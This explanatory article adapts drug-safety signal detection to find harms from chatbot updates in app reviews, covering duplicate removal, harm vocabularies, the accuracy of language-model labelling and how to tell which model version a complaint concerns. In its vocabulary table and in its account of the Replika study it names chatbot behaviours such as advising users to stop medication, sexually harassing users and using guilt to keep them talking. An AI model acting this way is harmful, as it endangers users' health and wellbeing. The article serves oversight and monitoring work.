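# Using drug-safety signal detection to spot harms from chatbot updates in app reviews

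## Drug side-effect reports and app reviews

Disproportionality analysis is a statistical method for finding unknown side effects of medicines. It is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they reach the market. Regulators and drug companies collect reports from people who suspect that a medicine has harmed someone. The method flags events that make up a larger share of reports on one drug than of reports on other drugs.

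The same arithmetic could in principle be applied to chatbot reviews. Companies update their chatbot apps often, users leave public reviews in the app stores, and many reviews carry the number of the version on the reviewer's phone. If an update made a chatbot harmful in a new way, such as by encouraging people to stop taking their medication, complaints about that might make up a larger share of reviews for the new version than for earlier ones. Medicine has used the method for decades, but no published study appears to have applied it to chatbot reviews sorted by version. Whether it would work depends on how closely a review resembles a side-effect report.

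### Why regulators collect reports

A clinical trial can miss a harm because too few people take part. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials before approval. The chance that the drug causes liver failure in at least one of them is about 26 percent, and a single case would be easy to attribute to another cause. If a million people take the drug after approval, it will cause liver failure in about 100.

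Besides being small, drug trials are short and narrow in scope, and their participants may not reflect the variety of real patients (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*). Delayed reactions also remain uncertain when a drug is approved (Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura, 2025, *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*).

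Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide, which many women took in pregnancy, caused thousands of birth defects. According to Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, Western countries responded in the early 1960s by requiring extensive studies before a drug could go on sale and setting up national systems to receive reports of side effects afterwards. Stricker judges that these systems, together with the medical literature, have been the most effective way to recognise new adverse reactions since then.

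### What a report contains and who sends it

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report of a harmful event that the sender suspects a product caused. In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, encourages anyone who experiences a suspected side effect to report it, even when the cause is unclear.

Drug side-effect reports are fairly detailed. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, a study of the World Health Organization's database, lists the year, the country and the type of reporter; the patient's age and sex; when the reaction began and ended, and its outcome; and why and when the patient took the drug. The reporter also marks each drug as suspected, as interacting with another, or as only taken at the same time. *Direct-acting oral anticoagulants (DOACs) in pregnancy*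 adds the dose, past treatment, other illnesses, and the results of dechallenge (whether the event stops when the patient stops taking the drug) and rechallenge (whether it returns when the patient resumes it). Coders then translate the description into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that a computer can count reports of the same reaction together.

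In practice, many fields are empty. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, found that 38.5 percent of the US reports lacked age and 12.4 percent lacked sex.

The main source of drug side-effect reports varies by country. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, compared four databases, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines and reports with no reporter type. In the US database, consumers sent 53.4 percent of the reports, physicians 25 percent and lawyers 2.5 percent. In the Japanese database, physicians sent 70.5 percent and consumers 7.4 percent. The US figure is relevant to app reviews because it shows that regulators already apply signal detection to reports in which laypeople are the largest group. Unlike app reviewers, however, consumers who report a side effect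 answer questions about one particular event.

### The large databases

One of the three main collections of drug side-effect reports is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), built by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It held 26.3 million reports at the end of 2025, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. The FDA moved the FAERS data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), when AEMS launched on 11 March 2026. In its announcement, the FDA described AEMS as the successor to seven databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines and medical devices to tobacco and animal food. Much of the research literature still uses the name FAERS.

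EudraVigilance is the European Union's counterpart. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), it holds 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million individual cases. There are more reports than cases because a case can receive further reports as more information arrives.

The largest of the three is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization. It dates from 1968 and pools reports from over 160 countries. The profile article *VigiBase* (2026) states that the database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, about four fifths of them on medicines and the rest on vaccines.

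These totals cannot be added to get a world total, because Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that VigiBase and FAERS had in common. Counts of a single database can also differ. Lakhan found 32.8 million FAERS reports in the public AEMS dashboard on the day AEMS opened, some 6.5 million more than Panajotovikj and Mestres had counted ten weeks earlier. Fewer than 400,000 of Lakhan's reports dated from 2026, so new reports cannot explain the gap, and the two counts must use different definitions. Counts of app reviews will have a smaller version of the same problem when users edit a review or post it twice.

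### Comparing shares when nobody knows the rate

Estimating how often a drug causes an event requires knowing how many people had the event and how many took the drug. The databases contain neither number, and the FDA warns users of its dashboard that they cannot estimate rates of occurrence from the reports.

Some side effects are lost at each stage of reporting. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages. Someone has to take the drug, suffer the event, recognise it as a possible reaction and report it, and then a coder has to choose a term for it. Willingness to report varies with the event's severity, the drug's novelty and press attention. Raw counts are therefore a poor guide to danger. Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune diseases, had the most US reports in Lakhan's ranking, with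 662,612; aspirin had 492,061. Wide use and long years on the market push up such totals whether or not a drug is especially harmful.

Analysts work around the missing figures by making comparisons within the database. They compare the share of reports on the drug of interest (the foreground) that mention the event with the same share for a background, usually the reports on all other drugs. Tan and colleagues explain that this is necessary because the databases contain only people who took some drug, which leaves the reports on other drugs as the best available substitute for an untreated group.

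In an invented example, a database holds 2,000 reports on drug A, and 40 of them (2 percent) mention liver injury. It also holds a million reports on other drugs, and 5,000 of those (0.5 percent) mention liver injury. If drug A resembled the other drugs, about 10 of its reports would mention liver injury, so the actual number is four times what would be expected.

If twice as many people had taken drug A, it would have about 4,000 reports, 80 of them on liver injury, and the share would still be 2 percent. If doctors and patients report only one event in twenty, the share also stays the same, as long as that fraction is the same for all of drug A's side effects, because both numbers shrink by the same factor. People may even report liver injury more readily than headaches without distorting the comparison much, provided they do so to the same degree for every drug. The comparison is distorted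 when people report a particular event more or less readily for one drug than for others, as they might after a newspaper story about drug A and liver injury.

The drawback of using shares is that they always add up to 100 percent. If a drug doubled the frequency of every kind of event, its shares would stay the same and nothing would stand out. And if drug A stopped causing headaches, liver injury would make up a larger share of its reports even though no additional patients had been harmed.

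### From reading by hand to routine screening

In the early years, experts read the reports one at a time. Stricker describes this as cheap and flexible, but says it depended on the quality of the reader, who could lose sight of the overall picture when many reports arrived. In 1974 the statistician David Finney proposed comparing the share of a drug's reports that mention an event with the same share for all other drugs. He suggested a significance test on a two-by-two table, with the drug against all other drugs and the event against all other events.

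Regular use of the idea came much later. Fusaroli and colleagues date its first implementation to 1992, when Stricker and Tijssen published a study of the antibiotic cefaclor that expressed the comparison as an odds ratio. Routine screening began in the late 1990s at a handful of organisations, including the WHO programme. There, Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998) introduced a Bayesian version in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* and recommended it as an aid to experts facing very large numbers of reports. The proportional reporting ratio, the simplest of the measures now in use, followed in a 2001 paper.

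*Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) reports that the WHO programme's routine screening picked out a link between the epilepsy drug topiramate and glaucoma, and another between a common class of antidepressants and withdrawal symptoms in newborns. Both links later became established.

Wider access to drug side-effect reports has brought problems as well as benefits. Fusaroli and colleagues describe a rapid increase in papers that infer causation from disproportionality alone, and they blame public databases, deceptively simple calculations and the rise of large language models. App reviews are just as public and the calculations are just as easy, so researchers are bound to be tempted to draw the same kind of conclusion from them.

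### What an alert means

When a statistic for a product and event crosses a chosen threshold, the analyst has an alert, which pharmacovigilance papers usually call a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, distinguish it from a signal in the full sense and from a risk, which people confuse with it. A signal in the full sense is information that suggests a possible new causal link and is strong enough to justify an investigation. To establish one, analysts must check that the link is new and review the reports clinically. A risk is the probability that harm will occur in a population, combined with its severity. In the liver example, a ratio of four would therefore mean that liver injury makes up four times its usual share of the reports for drug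 A, not that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely.

An alert can also arise when the drug did not cause the harm. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 VigiBase reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected from the background. People take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. When the researchers compared only reports on patients with diabetes, they found 81 against 166 expected, and the apparent link reversed.

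In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, which came from screening EudraVigilance and from other sources such as the scientific literature. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, but the EMA had validated only 33 of them; the other 27 came from national regulators. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended new wording in the product information for 26 of the 60 and was still evaluating 21. A team that monitors chatbot reviews should also expect most of its alerts to lead to no action.

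### From drugs to app versions

Each element of drug monitoring has a counterpart in the proposed monitoring of reviews, though some of the pairs fit loosely.

| Drug monitoring | Review monitoring | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | App version | The company can change the language model on its servers without issuing a new app version |
| Adverse event | Harm complaint: a review saying that the chatbot's behaviour hurt or endangered someone | MedDRA supplies ready-made terms for drugs; an analyst of reviews has to write the categories first |
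| Spontaneous report | Review | People send reports because they suspect harm; many reviews are praise, or complaints about price |
| Reports on other drugs | Reviews of other versions | Drugs are on sale side by side; app versions mostly follow one another |
| Patients who took the drug | People who used the version | The developer may have usage figures, but outsiders rarely do |
| Side effects already in the product information | Problems the developer has already acknowledged | Developers have no standard document for this |
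| Withdrawal from the market | Rollback to an earlier version | A rollback can take hours and reach nearly everyone |

The comparison with other versions, listed in the table, has an advantage and a drawback. The false stroke alert arose because patients on insulin have a different disease from patients on other drugs. Successive versions of one chatbot share most of their users and purposes, so this kind of error should be smaller. But the new version's reviews come from later weeks than the old version's, so the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a price rise or a news story, get mixed up with those of the update.

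Rollbacks may provide better evidence for chatbots than dechallenges do for drugs. A dechallenge usually involves one patient stopping one medicine. A developer that restores an earlier version of a chatbot performs something like a dechallenge on all its users at once, and an analyst can check whether the share of harm complaints falls. Releasing the same change again later amounts to a rechallenge.

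An app review contains much less information than a drug side-effect report. It has a star rating, some text, a date and often a version number. A hypothetical two-star review of version 7.4 might read, "It told my sister she could skip her tablets." A drug-safety assessor would want to know the sister's age and illness, what she had typed, how long she had used the app, whether she did skip the tablets and what happened then. The review contains none of this, and an outside analyst usually cannot ask the reviewer.

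Missing ages make single cases vague, and they also prevent comparisons within age groups, which can reveal that a signal is false. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of growth retardation with polio vaccine where they expected 11. Most people who receive the vaccine are small children, the same group in whom doctors notice poor growth. When the researchers compared within age groups, the excess disappeared, with 34 reports against 31 expected among children between 28 days and two years old. They could do this because enough of the reports gave an age. If an update happened to bring many teenagers to a chatbot, complaints typical of teenagers would rise in the same way, but the reviews would not include the ages needed to separate them.

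## Turning reviews into countable complaints

To compare app versions, an analyst needs to know how many reviews users wrote for each version and how many of those reviews complain of a particular harm. App stores supply only text, so the analyst has to decide which reviews to keep, what counts as a complaint and how to find the complaints. Poor decisions at this stage can create or hide a difference between versions.

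### Collecting reviews

The analyst should collect every review of the chatbot, including positive ones, and store its text, star rating, date and version number. Researchers who study reviews for other purposes often discard most of them. For *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026) kept 1.04 million of 4.18 million Google Play reviews. They removed 1.74 million that predated the apps' generative AI features, 915,000 that had three words or fewer, and 494,000 that a language model classed as uninformative.

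This made sense for their purpose of learning what users talk about. But a monitoring system should keep reviews such as "great app" in its totals. The number of such reviews can change from one version to the next, and if the analyst has thrown them away, the share of complaints will appear to change too.

### Removing duplicates

Drug databases contain duplicates because a patient and a doctor may both report the same event, or several manufacturers may send in the same case. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 FAERS reports from 12 drug-safety reviews and classed 901 of them as duplicates, in 237 sets. The proportion ranged from none to 94 percent across the 12 reviews, so the overall figure of 39 percent is a poor guide to the whole database. All the copies carried the same event terms in only 29 percent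 of the sets. A program that looked for matching event terms would therefore have missed most of the duplicates.

Comparing the wording works better. The researchers used a language model to score how similar two reports were. At a cutoff of 0.72, this method caught 96 percent of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6 percent of other pairs. But when they compared only reports from the same safety review, which concerned the same drug and the same problem, a cutoff of 0.76 led the method to catch 92 percent of duplicate pairs and wrongly flag 30 percent of the others.

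The second result is the relevant one for chatbots. If an update leads a chatbot to tell people to stop their medication, many users will describe the same thing in similar words. A program that deleted similar reviews would remove real complaints just when they were becoming common. It is safer to use similarity to pick out suspicious pairs of reviews, then check account names, dates and whether long passages match exactly. Very short reviews need an exemption, because thousands of people independently write "good app".

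Copied text can also come from different people acting together. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, where they expected 101. Most of the reports arrived in 2018 and 2019, and nearly all of those listed the same seven events, including hair loss and "injury". That combination appeared only six other times in VigiBase, and the researchers think a single court case probably produced the reports. After they removed every report with the combination, 67 remained, where they expected 97. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) recommends setting such clusters aside in app reviews too, because the volume of coordinated reviews does not make them reliable.

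The analyst must also choose which copy to keep. *Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to anti-osteoporosis drugs*, a study of FAERS reports, keeps the most recent version of each case, but Janiczak and colleagues know of no published research on which choice is best. If a user complains about app version 7.3 and edits the review after installing 7.4, keeping the latest text would count the complaint against 7.4. A better rule is to keep the earliest text that contains the complaint. This requires saving copies of reviews regularly, because an edit replaces the old text.

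### How MedDRA organises side effects

Coders for FAERS, EudraVigilance and VigiBase all use MedDRA, a dictionary of standard medical terms. Its five levels run from very specific terms up to 27 broad classes such as infections (O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*). In an example from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, a coder who reads "queasy" chooses the preferred term "Nausea". That term falls under "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", then "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and, at the top, "Gastrointestinal disorders".

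Analysts usually count preferred terms, each describing a single medical concept, according to the TGA, Australia's medicines regulator. They can also count broader categories, or use a ready-made group of terms for one condition. Some of these groups have a narrow version, which retrieves fewer irrelevant reports, and a broad version, which misses fewer relevant ones.

The right level of grouping depends on the harm. One of Fusaroli and colleagues' examples is tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia that can cause infections by weakening the immune system. Under the single term "respiratory tract infection", the researchers found 3 reports against 2 expected, which is no evidence of a link. Coders had recorded other cases under many different terms, such as "pneumonia" and "sinusitis". Counting the wider group of respiratory infections gave 109 reports against 83 expected, and counting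 all infections gave 659 against 304.

Efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, presented the opposite problem. A broad group of terms for damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord had 23 reports against 16 expected, a difference small enough to be chance. Two specific kinds of nerve damage stood out clearly, with 10 reports of demyelinating polyneuropathy against 2 expected and 3 of Guillain-Barré syndrome against 0.1. More ordinary nerve complaints had hidden them in the broad group.

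### A vocabulary for chatbot harms

A chatbot vocabulary needs at least two levels, so analysts can count both specific complaints and the groups they fall into. Existing lists offer a starting point. *AICompanionBench* (2026) sorts conversations with companion chatbots into eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm, manipulation and verbal aggression, plus "no harm". *CompanionSafe* (2026) divides 13 categories into 135 specific behaviours, which a language model drafted and the researchers checked.

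Both lists describe conversations, in which the chatbot's words are visible. A review contains only a user's account of what the chatbot said, often in one sentence, so 135 terms would be far too many. The eight categories in *AICompanionBench* also leave out bad medical advice. Research on reviews does not fill this gap. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2026) surveyed 37 studies and found that safety, defined as physical or psychological harm to users, received much less attention than privacy and security.

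The following invented vocabulary would be small enough to try on a sample of reviews.

| Broad group | Specific terms |
|---|---|
| Dangerous health advice | Advised stopping prescribed medicine; advised an unsafe dose; discouraged seeing a doctor; unspecified |
| Self-harm | Encouraged self-harm or suicide; gave instructions; unspecified |
| Sexual conduct | Continued after a refusal; sent unrequested sexual images; sent sexual messages to a child; unspecified |
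| Manipulation | Discouraged contact with family or friends; used guilt to keep the user talking; unspecified |

The "unspecified" terms will get heavy use. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) sorted 800 complaints of sexual harassment by Replika, a companion chatbot, and 317 of them (40 percent) were too vague to assign to any particular situation. The specific codes were still useful. One, for unwanted exchanges of photos, covered 106 reviews, and the researchers noticed that these complaints were especially common in version 10.5 of the app.

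Each term needs a written definition with examples of what to include and exclude. "It told my sister she could skip her tablets" belongs under the first term in the table. "These bots are dangerous" does not count, because it describes no incident. "I cried for days after the update changed her personality" is harder to classify, because the user was hurt by losing a familiar companion, not by anything the chatbot said. Coders could reasonably include or exclude it, as long as they decide once, write the decision down and apply it to every version.

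To define their codes, two of the Replika researchers coded the same random tenth of the reviews, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the exercise with a new tenth. After three rounds, their agreement on each code, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.64 and 1. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The researchers also allowed several codes per review. *AICompanionBench* uses a single category per conversation, which would lose information if applied to a review complaining of both sexual messages and manipulation.

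A vocabulary also needs an owner who can add terms. MedDRA's maintainers publish new versions every March and September and accept change requests from users. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so they added 68 in a special release the following month.

### Labelling by language model in the Replika study

Once the vocabulary is set, a person or a program has to apply it to every review. A keyword or similarity search is not enough, because it finds examples without counting them all. For instance, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) searched 13,984 reviews of five companion apps for the 20 that best matched each behaviour of interest, then checked those by hand. This method can show that users have noticed a behaviour, but the cap of 20 rules out comparing how often they mention it.

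Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to screen reviews one by one, and their study shows where complaints can drop out.

| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| Collect English reviews from the US Google Play store, September 2017 to October 2023 | 154,315 |
| Drop 51,730 reviews with fewer than 6 or more than 68 tokens (words or parts of words) | 102,585 |
| Keep only reviews that a sentiment program rates as negative | 35,105 |
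| Keep only reviews that GPT-3.5 flags as harassment complaints | 1,040 |
| Read the flagged reviews and remove 240 false ones | 800 |

The researchers first wrote a definition of online sexual harassment, and two people used it to label 500 reviews. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.994. The researchers then put the definition into a prompt that asked the model to output 1 if the user complained of harassment and 0 otherwise. On the same 500 reviews, a version of kappa for more than two raters put agreement between the model and the two people at 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for GPT-4. They chose GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 cost much more.

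The researchers read all 1,040 flagged reviews, which was a good precaution because 23 percent had been flagged wrongly. But they did not read the 34,065 reviews that the model left unflagged, so the number of complaints it missed is unknown. If one in 1,000 of those reviews was a harassment complaint, the model missed 34 and found 96 percent of the total. If one in 100 was, it missed 341 and found only 70 percent. The 500 hand-labelled reviews cannot show which is closer, because the kappa score combines missed complaints with false flags. If those reviews were typical of the rest, they also included only about a dozen harassment complaints, too few for a reliable estimate.

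Reading a random sample of the unflagged reviews would have shown roughly how many complaints the model missed. If the researchers had read 1,000 and found no complaints, they could have been 95 percent confident that less than about 0.3 percent of the unflagged reviews were complaints. Under that limit, the model would have missed at most about 100 complaints and found at least 89 percent of the total.

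The two earlier steps, which together removed 119,210 reviews, could also have removed complaints. The researchers dropped long reviews to save money on labelling, though these are probably more likely to describe an incident in detail. Keeping only negative reviews also changes the comparison group.

### How well newer models label reviews

Researchers usually describe a classifier's accuracy with two figures, precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of flagged reviews that really are complaints; in the Replika study it was 77 percent. Recall is the fraction of complaints that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

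*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) tested language models on 938 sentences that people had labelled with eight emotions or as neutral. The best model, which received the human labellers' guidelines and some examples, had an average F1 of 0.64 across the categories. Smaller models trained for the task did worse, and at first failed to detect some of the rarest emotions at all. Complaints of harm may be easier to label, because events such as bad medical advice are less vague than emotions. But such complaints are rare, and rarity caused much of the difficulty in this study.

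Models score higher on simpler questions. In *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether models could identify reviews that mentioned an app's AI features, and the open model Llama-3 70B achieved an F1 of 0.94. This test was easier than monitoring for harms, partly because about 40 percent of the reviews mentioned AI features, whereas harm complaints may be fewer than one in 100. The researchers also tested the models only on the 270 reviews whose labels both annotators had agreed on, which excluded the doubtful cases. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which a third person decides the disputed cases and they stay in the test.

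Llama-3 70B's F1 fell from 0.90 with a bare question to 0.79 when Chhetri and colleagues added explicit decision rules to the prompt. They also found that models guessed an app's features from its name. A harm classifier should therefore see only the text of a review. Seeing the version number as well might bias the classifier, or a human coder, against a version with a bad reputation.

A model can have high precision and still miss many relevant comments. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), ChatGPT's majority vote had a precision of 0.82 for comments about user-friendliness but a recall of only 0.49. With the first prompt in *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026), GPT-4.1 found every relevant review in a small test, but for two of the three apps, only about a third of the reviews it flagged were relevant.

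None of these tests involved harm complaints about chatbots, and several used models that newer ones now outperform, so a monitoring team has to measure precision and recall on its own reviews. It should sample flagged and unflagged reviews separately, because a single random sample would contain very few complaints.

### What labelling errors do to a comparison

In an invented example, versions 7.3 and 7.4 of a chatbot each have 10,000 reviews. Harm complaints make up 0.4 percent of the reviews for 7.3 and 1.2 percent for 7.4, so the true ratio is 3. The classifier catches 80 percent of harm complaints and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of other reviews.

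| | Version 7.3 | Version 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real harm complaints | 40 | 120 |
| Complaints the classifier catches | 32 | 96 |
| Other reviews it wrongly flags | 30 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 62 (0.62%) | 126 (1.26%) |

The ratio falls from 3 to 2.0. Nearly all the reviews are harmless, so even an error rate of 0.3 percent produces almost as many false complaints for version 7.3 as there are true ones. These false complaints are equally common in both versions, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

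The missed complaints do not change the ratio in this example, since 96 divided by 32 is still 3, but they would if the classifier missed a larger share of the complaints for one version than for the other. That could easily happen when an update causes a new kind of harm, which users describe in words that the prompt's examples do not cover. If the classifier caught only 40 percent of the complaints about version 7.4, it would find 48, and the ratio would be 1.5 even with every false flag removed.

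An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the shares with a formula. If *s* is the fraction of complaints that the classifier catches and *f* the fraction of other reviews that it wrongly flags, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the figures above, this recovers 0.4 and 1.2 percent. The result is very sensitive to *f*, though. If the analyst believed *f* was 0.5 percent when it was 0.3, the corrected ratio would be 6.4 instead of 3. When complaints are this rare, reading the flagged reviews is more reliable. There are only 188 here, and removing the false ones restores the ratio of 3.

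The reader can assign the specific terms at the same time. The result is a table of counts, shown here by broad group with invented figures.

| Version | All reviews | Health advice | Self-harm | Sexual conduct | Manipulation | Any harm complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 32 |
| 7.4 | 10,000 | 67 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 96 |

The groups add up to slightly more than the last column because a few reviews belong to two groups. Almost all of the increase comes from health advice, where the ratio is about 11.

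### Changing the classifier

Suppose instead that version 7.4 is no more harmful than 7.3, and that 0.4 percent of each version's reviews are harm complaints. On the day of the update, the monitoring team switches to a new language model that catches 95 percent of complaints but wrongly flags 0.9 percent of other reviews. For version 7.4, it flags 38 real complaints and 90 other reviews, 128 in total. The old model flagged 62 for version 7.3. The ratio is 2.1, slightly higher than the one the old model produced when harm really had tripled.

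A new prompt can have the same effect, as the drop from 0.90 to 0.79 in Chhetri and colleagues' test suggests. A new category can too. If the team adds a term for encouraging delusions and applies it only to new reviews, older versions will have no complaints coded under it, and the first few will look like a sudden problem.

Drug regulators face a mild form of this problem every six months, when MedDRA changes. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) tells organisations that exchange reports to coordinate the date on which they switch. A chatbot monitoring team can go further because it has all the old text. It should record which model, prompt and vocabulary produced each label. Whenever any of these changes, it should relabel the reviews of earlier chatbot versions before comparing them with reviews of the new one.

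## Finding out which model a complaint is about

Once the reviews have labels, the analyst has to determine which version of the language model each complaint is about. The version number in a review identifies only the app, and the company can change the model on its servers without updating the app. Each review therefore needs both an app version, which the store usually supplies, and a model version, which the analyst has to work out from other sources.

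### How a review gets its version number

Google's *Class UserComment* defines the version in a Google Play review as the one installed when the user wrote it, and warns that the field may be absent. It doesn't explain why, but *Filter and Sort Reviews*, a help page from AppFollow, which sells review-management software, gives a second-hand account. According to that page, Google cannot tell which version a review is about if the user has different versions of the app on several devices, and privacy settings can also hide the number.

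Untagged reviews are better kept as a separate group than assigned the newest version number, because many users will still have an older version. Analysts can then check whether harm complaints are about as common in that group as in the tagged reviews. Like complaints that a classifier misses, missing tags distort the comparison between versions mainly when they affect one version's complaints more than another's.

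Developers can download reviews through an API, but it returns only reviews from the past week that include text, according to Google's *Reply to Reviews*. Older reviews are in monthly files. Outsiders can't access either source and must collect reviews from the public store.

Developers can filter reviews by app version on Apple's website, as Apple's *View ratings and reviews* explains. To do the same, a program has to request the reviews for one particular version, as described in Apple's *Customer Reviews*. In a February 2026 post on Apple's forum, *Customer reviews missing app version and lastModified in API*, a developer complained that individual review records contain no version number, which meant listing every version of the app and requesting the reviews for each.

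### When a user edits an old review

Google Play and Apple's App Store both keep one current review per user for each app. Users can update a Google Play review at any time (Google, *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*). On the App Store, a new or edited review replaces the old one (Apple, *Ratings and reviews overview*).

Suppose a user praises version 7.3, then installs 7.4 and rewrites the review as a complaint. The monthly file described in Google's *Download and export monthly reports* gives separate dates for the first submission and the last update, so the analyst can see that the review was edited. The version number attached to the review could be either 7.3 or 7.4, because Google defines it by when the user wrote the review, which could mean the first draft or the latest one. Apple's downloaded record has no edit date, according to the forum post, although the website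 lets developers list edited reviews.

The saved copies used to help remove duplicates also solve most of this problem, because they show which two collections a complaint first appeared between. If it appeared after 7.4 was released but is still tagged 7.3, the user may have kept the old version or the tag may be out of date, so the review belongs in an "uncertain" group. The analyst should also use the store's dates rather than the collection date, since Google generally holds new reviews for about 24 hours before publishing them.

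### The Character AI study

The closest published study to the proposed method sorts reviews by app version, but it compares star ratings, not shares of complaints. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) covers 210,840 Google Play reviews, from May 2023 to September 2025, of Character AI, a chatbot that people use for role-play and company. It calculates the mean rating of each version and labels a version a "shock version" if its mean differs from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars.

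Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. In the 53,927 reviews with one or two stars, users complained mainly about content filters, logins, prices and advertising, technical faults, and conversations that had got worse. Many wanted an earlier version back. Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more words expressing anger or sadness than negative reviews of other versions.

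Some reviews came closer to harm complaints. In negative reviews that contained the word "mental", reviewers repeatedly warned of addiction and declining mental health. The researchers did not compare how often these warnings appeared in each version, so the study cannot show whether any update made them more common.

The 0.3-star rule is also risky when versions have few reviews. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars, which is plausible when many people give either one star or five, and two successive versions have 50 reviews each. The standard error of the difference between their means is

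1.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.32 stars.

Even if users liked every version equally, about 35 percent of versions would differ from the previous one by more than 0.3 stars, and the average change would be about 0.26 stars. Munira and Manikonda chose their threshold partly because the average change in their data was about 0.3 stars. With versions of this size, most of that change could be chance. Chance also tends to produce a fall followed by a rise, because a version that happens to get low ratings looks worse than the one before it and makes the next one look better.

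Munira and Manikonda do not report how many reviews each version had, so it is hard to know how much this matters. With 219 reviews per version, chance alone would push a change past the threshold about 5 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost never do so. Chance also does not explain well why falls are larger than rises. The simplest fix is to divide each change by its standard error, though Bayesian estimates work better for versions with very few reviews.

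Even with more reviews, average ratings would not detect rare harms well. In the earlier example, harm complaints tripled from 0.4 to 1.2 percent of reviews. If each additional complainer gave one star instead of four, the mean rating would fall by 0.008 × 3, or 0.024 stars, which is less than a tenth of the change needed to count as a shock.

### Changes on the company's servers

Sorting complaints by app version works only if the model changes when the app does. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's models without updating the app, and it records these changes by date in its *Model Release Notes*. In January 2026, for example, it made two changes that did not involve a new model. On 10 January, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering. On 22 January, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every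 conversation.

Two people using the same app version on the same day can also be talking to different models. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began giving paying users GPT-6 Sol. Users on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper plan, were to get GPT-6 Luna from the following day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Store reviews do not record the reviewer's plan.

Even one conversation can involve several models. In October 2025 OpenAI described an automatic router that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models it considered better at handling them. Anthropic says in its instructions to the chatbot Claude that a user may have chosen the model Fable 5 and had the query redirected. This matters for monitoring harm because the conversations most likely to lead to serious complaints may be the ones that a different model answers.

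An app built on another company's model can start answering differently without its developer changing anything. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began automatically sending requests for its Gemini 3.7 Flash model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which could have changed the answers given by companion apps that used the older model.

Some model changes are accidental. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater effect in the last week. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it could not easily tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

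Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes that affected different users at different times and so produced very different symptoms. One was just an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it on 20 April, after finding that it and other changes to the prompt had together made the tool worse at coding. Users in both episodes complained about quality, but a harmful change could reach users just as unevenly.

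### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

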